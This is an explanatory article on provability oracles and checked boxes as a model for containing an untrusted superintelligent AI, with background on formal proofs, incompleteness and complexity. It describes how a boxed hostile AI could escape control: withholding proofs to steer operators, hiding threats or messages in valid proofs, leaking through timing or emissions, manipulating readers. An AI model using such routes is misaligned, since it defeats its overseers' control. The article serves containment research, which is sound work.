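# Provability oracles as models of a boxed question-answering AI

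## What a provability oracle is and why it was proposed

A provability oracle is an imagined device that reports whether a mathematical statement has a proof in a given formal system. The system is usually Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), in which mathematicians can state and prove most of their results. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the device as a thought experiment about containment. They suppose that someone has built an AI far more capable than any person, that nobody trusts its goals, and that its owners still want to learn something from it. A provability oracle is close to the least they could ask for, because it gives only a yes or no answer to a question they chose beforehand, and every yes is backed by a proof.

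The operators choose a theorem in advance and write it in the exact notation of the formal system. They give it to the untrusted AI, the *prover*, which runs inside a *box* that cuts it off from the world except through a chosen output channel. The prover looks for a proof and submits what it finds to the *checker*, a simple program that the operators trust. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, including when the prover submits nothing. Only that digit leaves the box, and the operators then destroy the proof without reading it. The prover, checker and one-bit output together make a *checked box*.

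People might build a checked box, but not the *ideal provability oracle* of the definition, which always answers correctly. A 1 from either means that a proof exists. A "no" from the ideal oracle means that no proof exists, but a 0 from a checked box can also mean that the statement has a proof the prover lacked the ability or time to find, or that the prover could have found a proof but did not submit it, which is called *withholding*.

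### Formal systems and proofs

Mathematicians usually leave out of their proofs whatever a competent reader can fill in. A checker cannot fill in gaps, so a box whose proofs are checked must give stricter proofs, written in a formal system. A formal system consists of a language, which determines which strings of symbols count as statements; axioms, which are statements accepted without proof; and rules of inference, which allow new statements to be derived from earlier ones. A proof in the system is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, and the last statement is the theorem.

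Suppose a toy system has two axioms, "0 is even" and "if 0 is even then 2 is even", and one rule, which says that B follows from the statements A and "if A then B". Applying the rule to the two axioms proves that 2 is even.

1. 0 is even. (axiom)
2. If 0 is even then 2 is even. (axiom)
3. 2 is even. (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule)

A program can check this without any notion of what a number is. It compares lines 1 and 2 with the list of axioms, character by character, and finds a match for each. For line 3, it confirms that line 2 consists of "if", the text of line 1, "then", and the text of line 3.

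Finding a proof is harder than checking one. To reach "2 is even" by the rule, a program needs a statement A such that both A and "if A then 2 is even" have proofs, and nothing in the conclusion indicates what A might be. With two axioms there is little to try, but ZF has infinitely many (a few of them are patterns with a blank that any formula can fill), and A may be a statement of any length about any part of mathematics. A program could try every string in order of length, but there are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits. At 300 bits, which is fewer than forty characters of text, there are already more candidates than atoms in the observable universe. The search may therefore require great intelligence, while the check requires none, so the operators can leave the search to a machine they distrust and check the result with a program they understand.

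ZF has one kind of object, the set, and one basic relation, membership. One of its axioms makes any two sets with the same members identical, and another provides an infinite set. Mathematicians construct numbers, functions and spaces from sets, so statements about these become statements about sets. Many work in ZFC, which adds the axiom of choice. A question about provability must specify a system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, incompleteness results concern what one can derive in a particular system, not provability in an absolute sense, since any statement that lacks a proof in one system trivially has a proof in another that takes it as an axiom.

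### Two meanings of "oracle"

In computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, an oracle is a black box that gives the right answer to every question of some fixed kind. Theorists use oracles to compare problems. If an oracle for one problem would let a program solve a second, the second is in that sense no harder than the first. The ideal provability oracle is an oracle in this sense. The LessWrong post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* gives an example using Peano arithmetic, a formal system for the whole numbers. With an oracle that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, one can learn whether a statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic by asking about a program that lists every proof in turn and stops if it finds a proof of that statement.

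The word has another sense in AI safety, where an *oracle AI* is an AI meant only to answer questions. According to the EA Forum's *Oracle AI*, the idea apparently came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The argument for such a system is that it only answers, so people stand between its output and any action. But an answer detailed enough to be useful is also detailed enough to mislead or manipulate them, and a system with bad motives has reason to try. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a long academic paper on the idea, reviews methods of controlling an oracle AI, from physical confinement to shaping what it wants. It concludes that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

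*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) divides the AI sense of "oracle" further into a module queried for tasks in a single domain and a superintelligence that only answers questions. A box whose output is checked uses the superintelligence as if it were a single-domain module.

People who use the term "provability oracle" can confuse the mathematical sense of "oracle" with the AI sense. An oracle in computability theory is right by definition and has no goals, whereas an oracle AI may be wrong and may have goals. A checked box contains an oracle AI, and any reliability it has comes from the checker, which verifies an answer of 1 but not an answer of 0.

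### From answering questions to proving theorems

Criticism of oracle AI predates the proposal to box an AI and check its answers. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed what he described as a recurring proposal to build a superintelligence that answers human questions and does not act on its own. Its proponents usually told him that such a machine would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it would need goals to think at all, because it has to decide what to learn, how to attack a problem and which of all possible replies to give. He also argued that a powerful machine whose goal is to answer questions can satisfy that goal in ways nobody wanted, such as filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that take few resources to answer.

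He also thought one could not just forbid the machine to affect anything else. A running computer moves electrons and spins a hard drive, and the drive's gravity tugs slightly on objects in the next room. If the AI assigned infinite negative utility to every side effect, every action would carry the same infinite penalty, and the rule would no longer favour one action over another. Putting the AI in a solid box and letting it talk only to its operators leaves the operators exposed, since "human beings are not secure systems". He argued, too, that any oracle that can answer the plain-English question of what code would make an AI that always does the right thing must be as hard to build safely as that AI.

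In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he reconsidered the concept of an oracle AI every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important. He did not say that nobody could build one, and each time he asked himself how much safety it would provide.

Much of his case depends on an oracle that answers open questions in prose. An operator who has nothing to read is much harder to persuade. But the argument about goals applies however narrow the output is, so the designs that came next assume from the start that the boxed AI is hostile.

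Paul Christiano, then new to the subject and later a prominent alignment researcher, published two such designs on the forum LessWrong in December 2010. In the first, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the operators run an untrusted AI under encryption and ask it to write a different AI that is "certifiably friendly", meaning that a program can verify its good conduct. Such a program tests the new AI, which can send a message out only if it passes. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the proofs he had in mind would preserve good intentions that trusted programmers had put into a system, but would not establish that a finished mind supplied by a hostile superintelligence had good intentions. Christiano agreed that the test for friendliness was the weak point, but he defended the quarantine and thought Yudkowsky was underestimating how much it helps to have a superintelligence write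 the proof.

Christiano also added a note to that post that brings the proposal closer to a boxed AI whose answers are checked. He wrote that the same quarantine would work for any problem with a unique and verifiably correct answer. If the problem has several correct answers, the AI gains some influence by choosing among them.

That worry motivates the second post, Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). The AI is a genie in a bottle, hostile to humanity, that can speak only through a filter its owner controls. Christiano first considers a filter that lets a message through only if it solves the problem, for instance if it is a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He rejects this because a valid proof can still contain an encoded threat or other text that manipulates the reader. A long theorem has many valid proofs, and the genie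 would pick one that suited its purposes. He then has the filter report only whether the genie succeeded, which leaves two possible outputs that the owner can think through in advance. To stop the genie from signalling through the timing of its reply, the filter accepts messages only during, say, the first ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes.

This is effectively a boxed AI whose answers are checked, though it isn't called that. Christiano added a scheme of rewards and punishments to keep the genie from withholding answers, and later noted that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

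### The dialogue between Alice and Bob

The name comes from *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue by Yudkowsky and others on Arbital, a website intended as a successor to Wikipedia. The page is undated but most likely dates from around 2015 to 2017, five or more years after Christiano's posts. The LessWrong team, which later moved Arbital's public content to its own site, dates Arbital's alignment writing to that period in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* gives 2017 as the year the project ended. About halfway through, the dialogue changes from finished prose to lower-case notes under the words "Work in progress", and the checked theorem appears only in those notes.

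Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, since that sounds safe. Bob replies that "only answer questions" is itself a hard goal to formalise, and that if the builders get the AI's goals wrong, it will pursue something other than answering questions. He also objects that the restriction makes the AI less useful. An AI that could act in the world might protect people from the next dangerous AI. Using it that way would be a *pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's phrase for an action that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving the arrival of powerful AI. An oracle AI, which only answers questions, would be less able to do this. Bob would not think that loss worthwhile if an oracle AI were only 0.01% safer than an AI that acts on commands, or 99.9% as hard to build.

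Alice then offers one restriction after another.

She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the radio waves depend on the flow of electrons in the AI's transistors. She wraps the AI in three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers. She decides not to tell it about humans, but it may deduce a good deal from its own code. So she limits the answer to a few bits and, when Bob raises the timing of the reply, fixes the timing too.

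Once the channel is about as narrow as it can be, Bob asks what question anyone would use it for. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is the better way out of the danger from AI. Bob answers that she has no reason to believe the reply. An AI with the wrong goals might coordinate even with AIs that do not exist yet, and could choose its answer to steer the future towards one of them. This exchange explains the final design better than the earlier ones do. Limiting how much the AI can say does not stop it from saying something false, and even one bit can do damage if it settles a large decision and nobody can tell whether it is true.

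Alice's last version also deals with truth. The AI sends proofs of predetermined theorems in ZF to a verifier, which emits 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work", but adds that it is now useless. Alice proposes asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in ZF, and Bob asks how that would save the world. Arbital's *Boxed AI* makes the same complaint more generally, that the difficulty in boxing an AI is finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate the operators but that still carries information that matters to larger events.

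Alice then asks whether the AI might suggest theorems as well as prove them, and Bob refuses. An AI that picks the theorem can propose an outline of a new AI design, attach a proof, and hide a trap in the design. A checker can test a proof from a hostile AI, but no checker tests whether the theorem was safe to ask about, so much of the safety argument depends on the theorem being "predetermined".

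### What the safety case assumes

Bob says "might", and he does not spell out what would have to hold. The design needs at least four things.

The formal system has to be sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. If ZF contained a contradiction, every statement in its language would be provable, and a prover that found the contradiction could make the checker output 1 for any statement it was given. The checker also has to be correct, because the prover is searching for a string that makes it output 1, and a string that exploits a bug would work as well as a proof.

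The box must not leak information through unintended outputs, which include heat, radio emissions, the timing of the reply, and any proof that survives for someone to read.

The last assumption concerns the prover's ability to withhold a proof. If the first three assumptions hold, the prover cannot obtain a 1 for a statement that has no proof, but it can always obtain a 0 by submitting nothing. It therefore chooses which digit the operators see for any theorem it can prove, and if it can predict what they will do after each digit, it can choose between the two outcomes. The safety case requires either that the prover does not aim to use this choice against the operators or that they would be safe whichever digit they saw.

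## What "provable" and "not provable" tell the asker

An ideal provability oracle for a formal system T answers yes to a statement φ if T proves φ, and no otherwise. Neither answer is directly about whether φ is true. The asker has to rely on T to conclude that a provable statement is true, and has to choose the statement carefully to learn much from "not provable".

An answer of "not provable" for φ does not mean that T refutes φ, because T may not prove not-φ either. To learn whether T proves φ, refutes it, or does neither, the asker has to ask about both φ and not-φ.

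| Answer about φ | Answer about not-φ | What the asker learns |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | T proves φ |
| no | yes | T refutes φ |
| no | no | φ is *independent* of T: T neither proves nor refutes it |
| yes | yes | T is *inconsistent*: it proves a contradiction |

The best-known independent statement of set theory is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that ZF, if it is consistent, neither proves nor refutes it, so an ideal oracle for ZF would answer no when asked about the hypothesis and no when asked about its negation. The asker can detect inconsistency with one question, by asking about "0 = 1". An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a no shows that T is consistent.

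Any system that proves only truths and can express facts about programs has independent statements. In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) explains this using the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops ("halts") or runs forever. Suppose T proved every true statement about programs and no false one. A program could then decide whether any program M halts by listing T's proofs until it reached a proof of "M halts" or "M never halts". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M, so no such T exists.

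UNC's course handout *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011) constructs a specific example. Let D be a program that takes the code of another program P, searches T for a proof of "P never halts when run on its own code", and halts only if it finds one. If D halted when run on its own code, it would have found a proof that it never does, and T would have proved something false. So if T proves only truths, D runs forever on its own code, and T cannot prove this.

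Some weaker systems can prove or disprove every statement they can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and Euclidean geometry in a suitable formal language. An ordinary program can work out the answers in both systems, so nobody would need an oracle for them.

### An oracle for proofs is also an oracle for halting

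For stronger systems, the ideal oracle can solve problems that no program can. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, by the LessWrong user cousin_it, shows that an oracle for Peano arithmetic (PA) would decide the halting problem.

1. Take any program M. In the language of arithmetic, write the statement "there is a number N such that M halts after N steps", and ask the oracle whether PA proves it.
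2. Suppose the oracle answers yes. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary whole numbers, so whatever PA proves about them is true. There is such an N, and M halts.
3. Suppose the oracle answers no. If M did halt, after a million steps for example, PA could prove it by writing out all million steps, and the oracle would have answered yes. So M never halts.

Conversely, a halting oracle can decide whether PA proves φ, because it can determine whether a program that searches PA's proofs and stops when it finds a proof of φ ever halts.

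One reader of *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* objected that PA cannot settle whether every program halts, giving the example of a program that searches PA for a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does. Others replied that PA does not have to settle this, because the oracle answers no to "does PA prove that this program halts?" and the asker can then use step 3 to conclude that it runs forever. The reader withdrew the objection.

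Another criticism in the same discussion held up. If PA were inconsistent, its oracle would answer yes to everything and would be useless for deciding what halts, so the argument assumes something about PA that the post had left unstated. A longer comment worked out exactly what a system T needs:

- T proves every true statement about a finite computation, such as "M halts after 40 steps" or "M is still running after 40 steps".
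- Every statement of the form "M halts" that T proves is true.

Step 3 uses the requirement about finite computations, which logicians call Σ<sub>0</sub>-completeness, and step 2 uses the one about halting claims, which they call Σ<sub>1</sub>-soundness. Almost any system with basic facts about addition, multiplication and order has Σ<sub>0</sub>-completeness. Σ<sub>1</sub>-soundness is stronger than consistency but much weaker than the requirement that everything T proves is true. For instance, T could prove false statements about infinite sets even if every program it proves to halt does halt.

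Consistency is not enough, because a consistent system can still prove something false. ZF\* is ZF with one more axiom, "ZF is inconsistent". If ZF is consistent, so is ZF\*, because a contradiction in ZF\* would amount to a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (explained below) rules out. Aaronson calls such a system a "self-hating theory". Suppose a program K lists ZF's proofs and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. ZF\* proves that K halts, since that is equivalent to its extra axiom. An ideal oracle for ZF\* therefore correctly answers yes when asked whether "K halts" is provable. But if ZF is consistent, K runs forever, so an asker who reasoned as in step 2 would be wrong.

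The asker could try to expose the error by asking about particular numbers. ZF\* proves that K is still running after 1 step, after 2 steps, and after any other number of steps the asker names, so the oracle answers no each time to "K has halted by then". ZF\* also proves that K halts after some number of steps. This is not a contradiction, because no single proof in ZF\* can check infinitely many numbers one at a time. The axioms have *non-standard models*, structures that satisfy every axiom but contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In a model of ZF\*, the step at which K halts is one of those extra numbers.

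An oracle for ZF\* could still help an asker decide which programs halt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if a program can list the members of a set, then any consistent system that contains a small amount of arithmetic has a formula that it proves of exactly those members. A program can list the halting programs by running all programs in parallel. So ZF\* has a formula that it proves of exactly the halting programs, and an asker who used that formula instead of the plain words "M halts" would get the right answers. To rely on the plain words, the asker needs the system to be Σ<sub>1</sub>-sound.

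### One oracle for every formal system

The choice of ZF hardly matters for an ideal oracle. Someone with an oracle for PA can use it to find out whether ZFC, a far stronger system, proves φ. They write a program that lists the proofs of ZFC and halts if it reaches a proof of φ, then ask the oracle whether PA proves that this program halts. By the argument above, the answer is yes exactly when ZFC proves φ. The same method works for every system whose proofs a program can check.

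The oracle's yes means only that PA proves "ZFC proves φ". PA may have no proof of φ itself, so it has not gained the strength of ZFC. A commenter on the post described the difference between weak and strong systems as one of confidence, with the stronger system asserting φ and the weaker one proving only that the stronger system proves φ. The trick also works only for systems whose proofs a program can list. No program can list all the truths about the whole numbers, and no chain of such questions about PA's proofs turns the PA oracle into an oracle for arithmetical truth.

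The post's author also asked whether some formal system might have an oracle that no program could replace but that was too weak to decide the halting problem. The commenters concluded that such systems exist, though they appear to be built for the purpose. The oracles for the systems mathematicians work in are interchangeable.

### Asking about the Riemann hypothesis

In the Arbital dialogue, Alice proposes to ask whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis. Because of the form of the hypothesis, she could ask a more informative question.

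Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeros of a function of complex numbers, but it has equivalents that mention only whole numbers and some arithmetic. For a whole number n, let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H<sub>n</sub> be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every n satisfies

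σ(n) ≤ H<sub>n</sub> + e<sup>H<sub>n</sub></sup> ln(H<sub>n</sub>).

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. The right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds. If the hypothesis were false, some n would violate the inequality, and a program could confirm this by calculating both sides precisely enough.

So "a counterexample exists" is the same kind of statement as "M halts", where M tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on and halts at the first counterexample. Alice can now choose between two questions.

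If she asks whether ZF proves the hypothesis and the answer is yes, then the hypothesis is true as long as ZF is consistent, because if there were a counterexample, ZF would also prove the hypothesis false. She learns much less from a no, because the hypothesis might be false, or it might be true but not provable in ZF.

If she asks instead whether ZF proves that a counterexample exists, either answer tells her whether the hypothesis is true. If the answer is no, the hypothesis is true, because a calculation in ZF could verify any counterexample. She would learn this even if ZF could not prove the hypothesis. If the answer is yes, the hypothesis is false, provided that the halting claims ZF proves are true.

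The same method works for any claim that every whole number passes a test that a program can run, including claims that ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. Riebel (2023), in *The Undecidability of BB(748)*, discusses a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer) with 748 internal states that lists the proofs of ZFC and halts if and only if it finds a contradiction. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson began this line of work in 2016 with a bound of 7,910 states. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 in 2017, and Riebel cut the number to 745. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever and ZFC cannot prove that it does. An ideal oracle for ZFC would then answer no to "the machine never halts". Assuming ZFC's halting claims are true, it would also answer no to "the machine halts", and from that second no the asker can infer that the machine runs forever.

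With enough questions, an asker could go further and calculate BB(748), a number that ZFC cannot determine if it is consistent. BB(748) is the largest number of steps that any 748-state machine takes before halting, among those that do halt. There are finitely many such machines, so the asker could use the oracle to find out which of them halt, run each of those to the end, and count the steps in the longest run. Riebel explains that ZFC, if consistent, cannot settle the value because anyone who knew it could run the contradiction-seeking machine for that many steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that it never would. With the oracle's answers, the calculation is possible in principle, but it would take far longer than any physical computer could run.

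Even an ideal oracle may not settle whether a statement of a more complicated form is true. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. No finite calculation could confirm it, and none could refute it, because a larger pair might always turn up later. If ZF neither proved nor refuted the conjecture, the oracle would answer "not provable" for both it and its negation, which would leave open whether the conjecture is true. The continuum hypothesis is harder still, since some philosophers and mathematicians doubt that it has a definite truth value.

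### Why T cannot certify itself

Each inference from "provable" to "true" relies on T. An asker might hope to check T with the oracle, starting with whether T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the proof, which runs roughly as follows.

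1. Gödel showed how to write a statement G such that T proves "G is true if and only if T does not prove G".
2. If T is consistent, T does not prove G. A proof of G would be a finite object that T could verify, so T would also prove "T proves G", and from that, by step 1, it would prove not-G.
3. The reasoning in step 2 is elementary enough to carry out inside T. So T proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G".
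4. Now suppose that T proves "T is consistent". By step 3, T proves "T does not prove G". By step 1, T then proves G itself. But step 2 showed that a consistent system does not prove G, so T is inconsistent.

An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. If the asker puts the statement "T is consistent" to an ideal oracle for T, a yes means that T is inconsistent and a no means that T is consistent. The asker can therefore learn from the oracle that T is consistent, but not through a proof in T.

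Knowing that T is consistent does not show that the halting claims it proves are true. ZF\* would pass the consistency test but still prove a false halting claim about K. The oracle could help with individual cases if the asker could check them in a system they already trusted, such as PA, but they would then be relying on that system instead. Aaronson points out that T cannot even formalise soundness in the full sense, meaning the truth of everything T proves.

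A stronger system does not end the regress either. Someone who believes that ZFC is consistent can add that belief as an axiom, a step that Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* describes for formal systems in general. The textbook chapter calls the result ZFC<sup>+</sup>. ZFC<sup>+</sup> proves that ZFC is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, so one adds another axiom to get ZFC<sup>++</sup>, and so on without end. This would not reassure someone who doubted ZFC, since ZFC<sup>+</sup> includes all of ZFC's axioms. (Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's, extends the limit to single statements: a system T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ.) The operators' confidence in ZF has to come from somewhere else, such as their understanding of the axioms and the fact that mathematicians have long looked for a contradiction without finding one.

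### What changes when the oracle is a box

The most striking inferences so far have used the answer "not provable", which a checked box cannot give. That answer can show that a program runs forever, that the Riemann hypothesis has no counterexample, or that T is consistent.

If the checker is correct, a 1 from the box is as reliable as the ideal oracle's yes, whatever the prover wanted. A 0 means only that no valid proof reached the checker in time. Christiano writes in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that the genie can then be dishonest only "by not finding a proof when it could have".

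| Statement submitted | Ideal oracle answers no | Checked box outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "M halts" | M runs forever | M may halt or run forever |
| "The Riemann hypothesis has a counterexample" | The hypothesis is true | The hypothesis may be true or false |
| "0 = 1" | T is consistent | T may be consistent or inconsistent |

A more intelligent or more honest prover would give fewer misleading 0s but could not eliminate them. Suppose the box always replies by a fixed deadline. Since the prover is a program, a box whose answers matched those of an ideal oracle for ZF would be a program that decides the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible. The box's 1s are correct, so its mistakes must all be 0s for statements that do have proofs. There must be infinitely many of these mistakes, because someone could correct a finite number by adding a list of exceptions to the program.

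A 0 can still be evidence. Suppose the operators think that φ has a proof with probability p, and that if a proof exists, the prover will submit it with probability q. After a 0, the probability that φ has a proof is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

With p = 0.5 and a capable, willing prover for which q = 0.9, a 0 lowers the probability that a proof exists from 50% to about 9%. With q = 0.1, it lowers it only to about 47%. Interpreting a 0, unlike a 1, therefore requires an estimate of q, which depends on the prover's abilities and aims. The operators built the box so that they would not have to trust either. They might estimate q by testing the prover on theorems with known proofs, but a hostile prover could prove those and withhold the proof that mattered.

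The operators can recover some of what the ideal oracle offers by rephrasing the question. They can submit both φ and not-φ, and a 1 for either shows that T proves that statement and, if T is consistent, does not prove the other. They can also submit "ZF does not prove φ", which is itself a mathematical statement, and a 1 would mean there is a proof that φ is not provable in ZF.

If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that a statement φ is unprovable in ZF. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof in ZF of "ZF does not prove φ" would yield a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the operators can submit "if ZF is consistent, then ZF does not prove φ", or use a stronger system that includes the consistency of ZF as an axiom. For the continuum hypothesis, Cohen's work provides a proof of the conditional statement. Operators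 who already rely on ZF assume little more by also assuming that it is consistent.

A stronger system can prove that some statements are unprovable in ZF, but no sound system can do this for all of them. If one could, a program could search for a proof of φ in ZF and, in parallel, for a proof in the stronger system that ZF does not prove φ. One of the searches would always succeed, so the program would decide provability in ZF. It could then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So whichever sound system the operators choose, there are statements for which the ideal oracle answers no and the checked box has no proof to confirm it.

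### Systems that may abstain

A recent theorem appears to further limit machines of this kind. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider AI systems that may answer "don't know". They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate, and *human-level* if it can solve, with nonzero probability, every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

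Their main case concerns a system A that examines programs and reports whether they always halt, whatever their input. They construct a program, which they call Gödel_program, that takes as input a program P together with what purports to be a step-by-step record of A examining P. It works like this:

1. It checks that every step in the record is one that A could really take.
2. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that P always halts, it runs P on this same input and then outputs something different from what P outputs.
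3. Otherwise it halts at once.

If A is accurate, Gödel_program always halts, because it runs P only after A has correctly concluded that P always halts. This argument is a proof for anyone who trusts A. But A can never conclude that Gödel_program always halts. If it did, there would be a valid record of A reaching that conclusion. Given its own code and that record, Gödel_program would run itself on the same input and then output something different from its own output, which is impossible.

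The theorem applies only if A is a program, because Gödel_program requires a record of A's steps. It therefore does not apply to the ideal provability oracle, which is equivalent to the halting problem and so cannot be a program.

It does apply to a checked box whose operators use it to verify programs. For a program P, they submit "P always halts" and read a 1 as "yes" and a 0 as "don't know". If the checker is correct and T proves no false statements of this form, the box is accurate. The operators then have a proof that the box's own Gödel_program always halts, but the box will never output 1 for that statement, whatever string the prover submits.

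The operators succeed here because their proof has an extra premise, that the box is accurate, and not because they reason better than the prover. This premise includes the soundness of T for claims about halting, which T cannot prove about itself, so the prover has no proof in T to submit. This is the limit set by the second incompleteness theorem, applied to a machine instead of a formal system. The operators could add the premise to T as an axiom, and the enlarged box could then verify the old Gödel_program, but as Panigrahy and Sharan note, it would have a new Gödel_program of its own.

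The theorem's practical effect seems small. It guarantees that some correct answers are missing but does not produce any false 1s, so it doesn't change the safety case. The statement the box fails on is built from a description of the box itself, and nothing in the result suggests that the box would fail on theorems about prime numbers. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as worst-case and accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that programs which refer to the system examining them may not be so far-fetched once AI systems are general-purpose. They also extend the theorem from halting to other behaviour, including whether a program ever enters a state defined in advance as harmful. Operators might encounter that version if they asked a box to certify software that itself used the box.

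Panigrahy and Sharan's result for time limits is closer to how a box would operate, since a box has a deadline. For any number of steps t, they construct a program that does not halt within t steps, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this in a few lines. If A is deterministic and accurate, it must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly t steps itself. In principle, anyone could check whether the program halts in time without assuming that A is accurate, by running it for t steps. But for a large enough t, the box would reach its deadline first and output 0.

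## Proofs of limited length, and how single bits yield whole answers

A box with a deadline can only test proofs up to some length, so its operators may as well ask whether φ has a proof of at most n symbols. No program can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof, but a program can always decide whether it has one of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length. The obstacle is the time this search takes.

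The question is much older than the idea of a boxed AI. In the letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) considered machines that decide whether a formula has a proof of length n, and asked how the number of steps grows with n for the best possible machine. He stated that it must grow at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than n or n², machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. A mathematician could pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, "there would be no point in thinking further about the problem". Gödel thought such slow growth entirely possible. It would cut a search through N candidates to about log N or (log N)² steps, and he knew of other finite problems where a clever method saves as much.

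*Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (Urquhart, 2010) reports that the letter came to light around 1989 and can be read as the first formulation of the problem now called P versus NP. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proves the lower bound that Gödel stated without proof.

If Gödel's machine found no proof of up to n symbols, none would exist, because its method finds every such proof. A box may output 0 even when such a proof exists.

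### The box as a SAT solver

A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a string that lets a program confirm the answer in polynomial time. The definition does not require a certificate for "no".

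The question "Does φ have a proof of at most n symbols?" is in NP, because the proof serves as a certificate that a checker can verify. The time allowed for checking depends on the length of the question, but the number one trillion takes only thirteen digits to write, and a trillion-symbol proof would be enormous compared with a question that short. Theorists therefore treat the limit as if it were written as n separate marks, so that the time allowed grows with n.

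Every question in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. On the same day, Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reported rumours of AI discoveries too dangerous to publish, but nobody has published a solution. If P equalled NP and someone had a practical algorithm, the operators could run the search with a program they trusted and would not need the box.

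The standard example of an NP question is *SAT*, short for satisfiability. The question is whether one can set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" the answer is yes, with x true and y false as a certificate. SAT is *NP-complete*, which means it is in NP and a fast program can translate any other NP question into it. Buss proved that bounded provability is NP-complete too, even for the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not".

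For a system like ZF, one can see why by translating in both directions.

- **From SAT to proofs.** Given a formula F, take the statement "some assignment makes F true". If F has a satisfying assignment, ZF has a short proof, which writes the assignment down and evaluates F. If F has none, ZF can refute the statement by going through every assignment, so a consistent ZF has no proof of it at all.
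- **From proofs to SAT.** Use one variable for each bit of a possible proof and one for each intermediate value in the checker's calculation. Write a formula requiring that every step of the calculation is right and that the checker outputs 1. Any assignment that satisfies it contains a valid proof.

A commenter on the Arbital dialogue by Yudkowsky and others made this comparison, writing that the box is equivalent to a good SAT solver "up to a constant factor". The commenter preferred this description because SAT solvers are better known and closer to practice. Another commenter thought readers would find it easier to imagine learning that a theorem is true without seeing the proof. The equivalence holds only for proofs of limited length, since an oracle with no limit decides the halting problem, which no SAT solver can do. "Constant factor" is also slightly too strong, because the translations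 guarantee only polynomial growth. But the comparison gives a fair idea of the prover's task. A prover may settle one theorem quickly and run out of time on another, as a SAT solver may with large formulas.

The operators can also replace the proof checker with a program that checks another kind of certificate, such as a circuit design that has to meet a specification. Alignment writers have called this more general box an *NP-Oracle AI*. For many NP questions, though, people want the certificate more than the yes, because engineers who learn that a suitable circuit exists still don't have its design. A proof can also be more useful than just knowing that a theorem is true. One reader commenting on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* pointed out that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also made great progress on the modularity conjecture, a deeper problem.

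### Messages hidden in valid proofs

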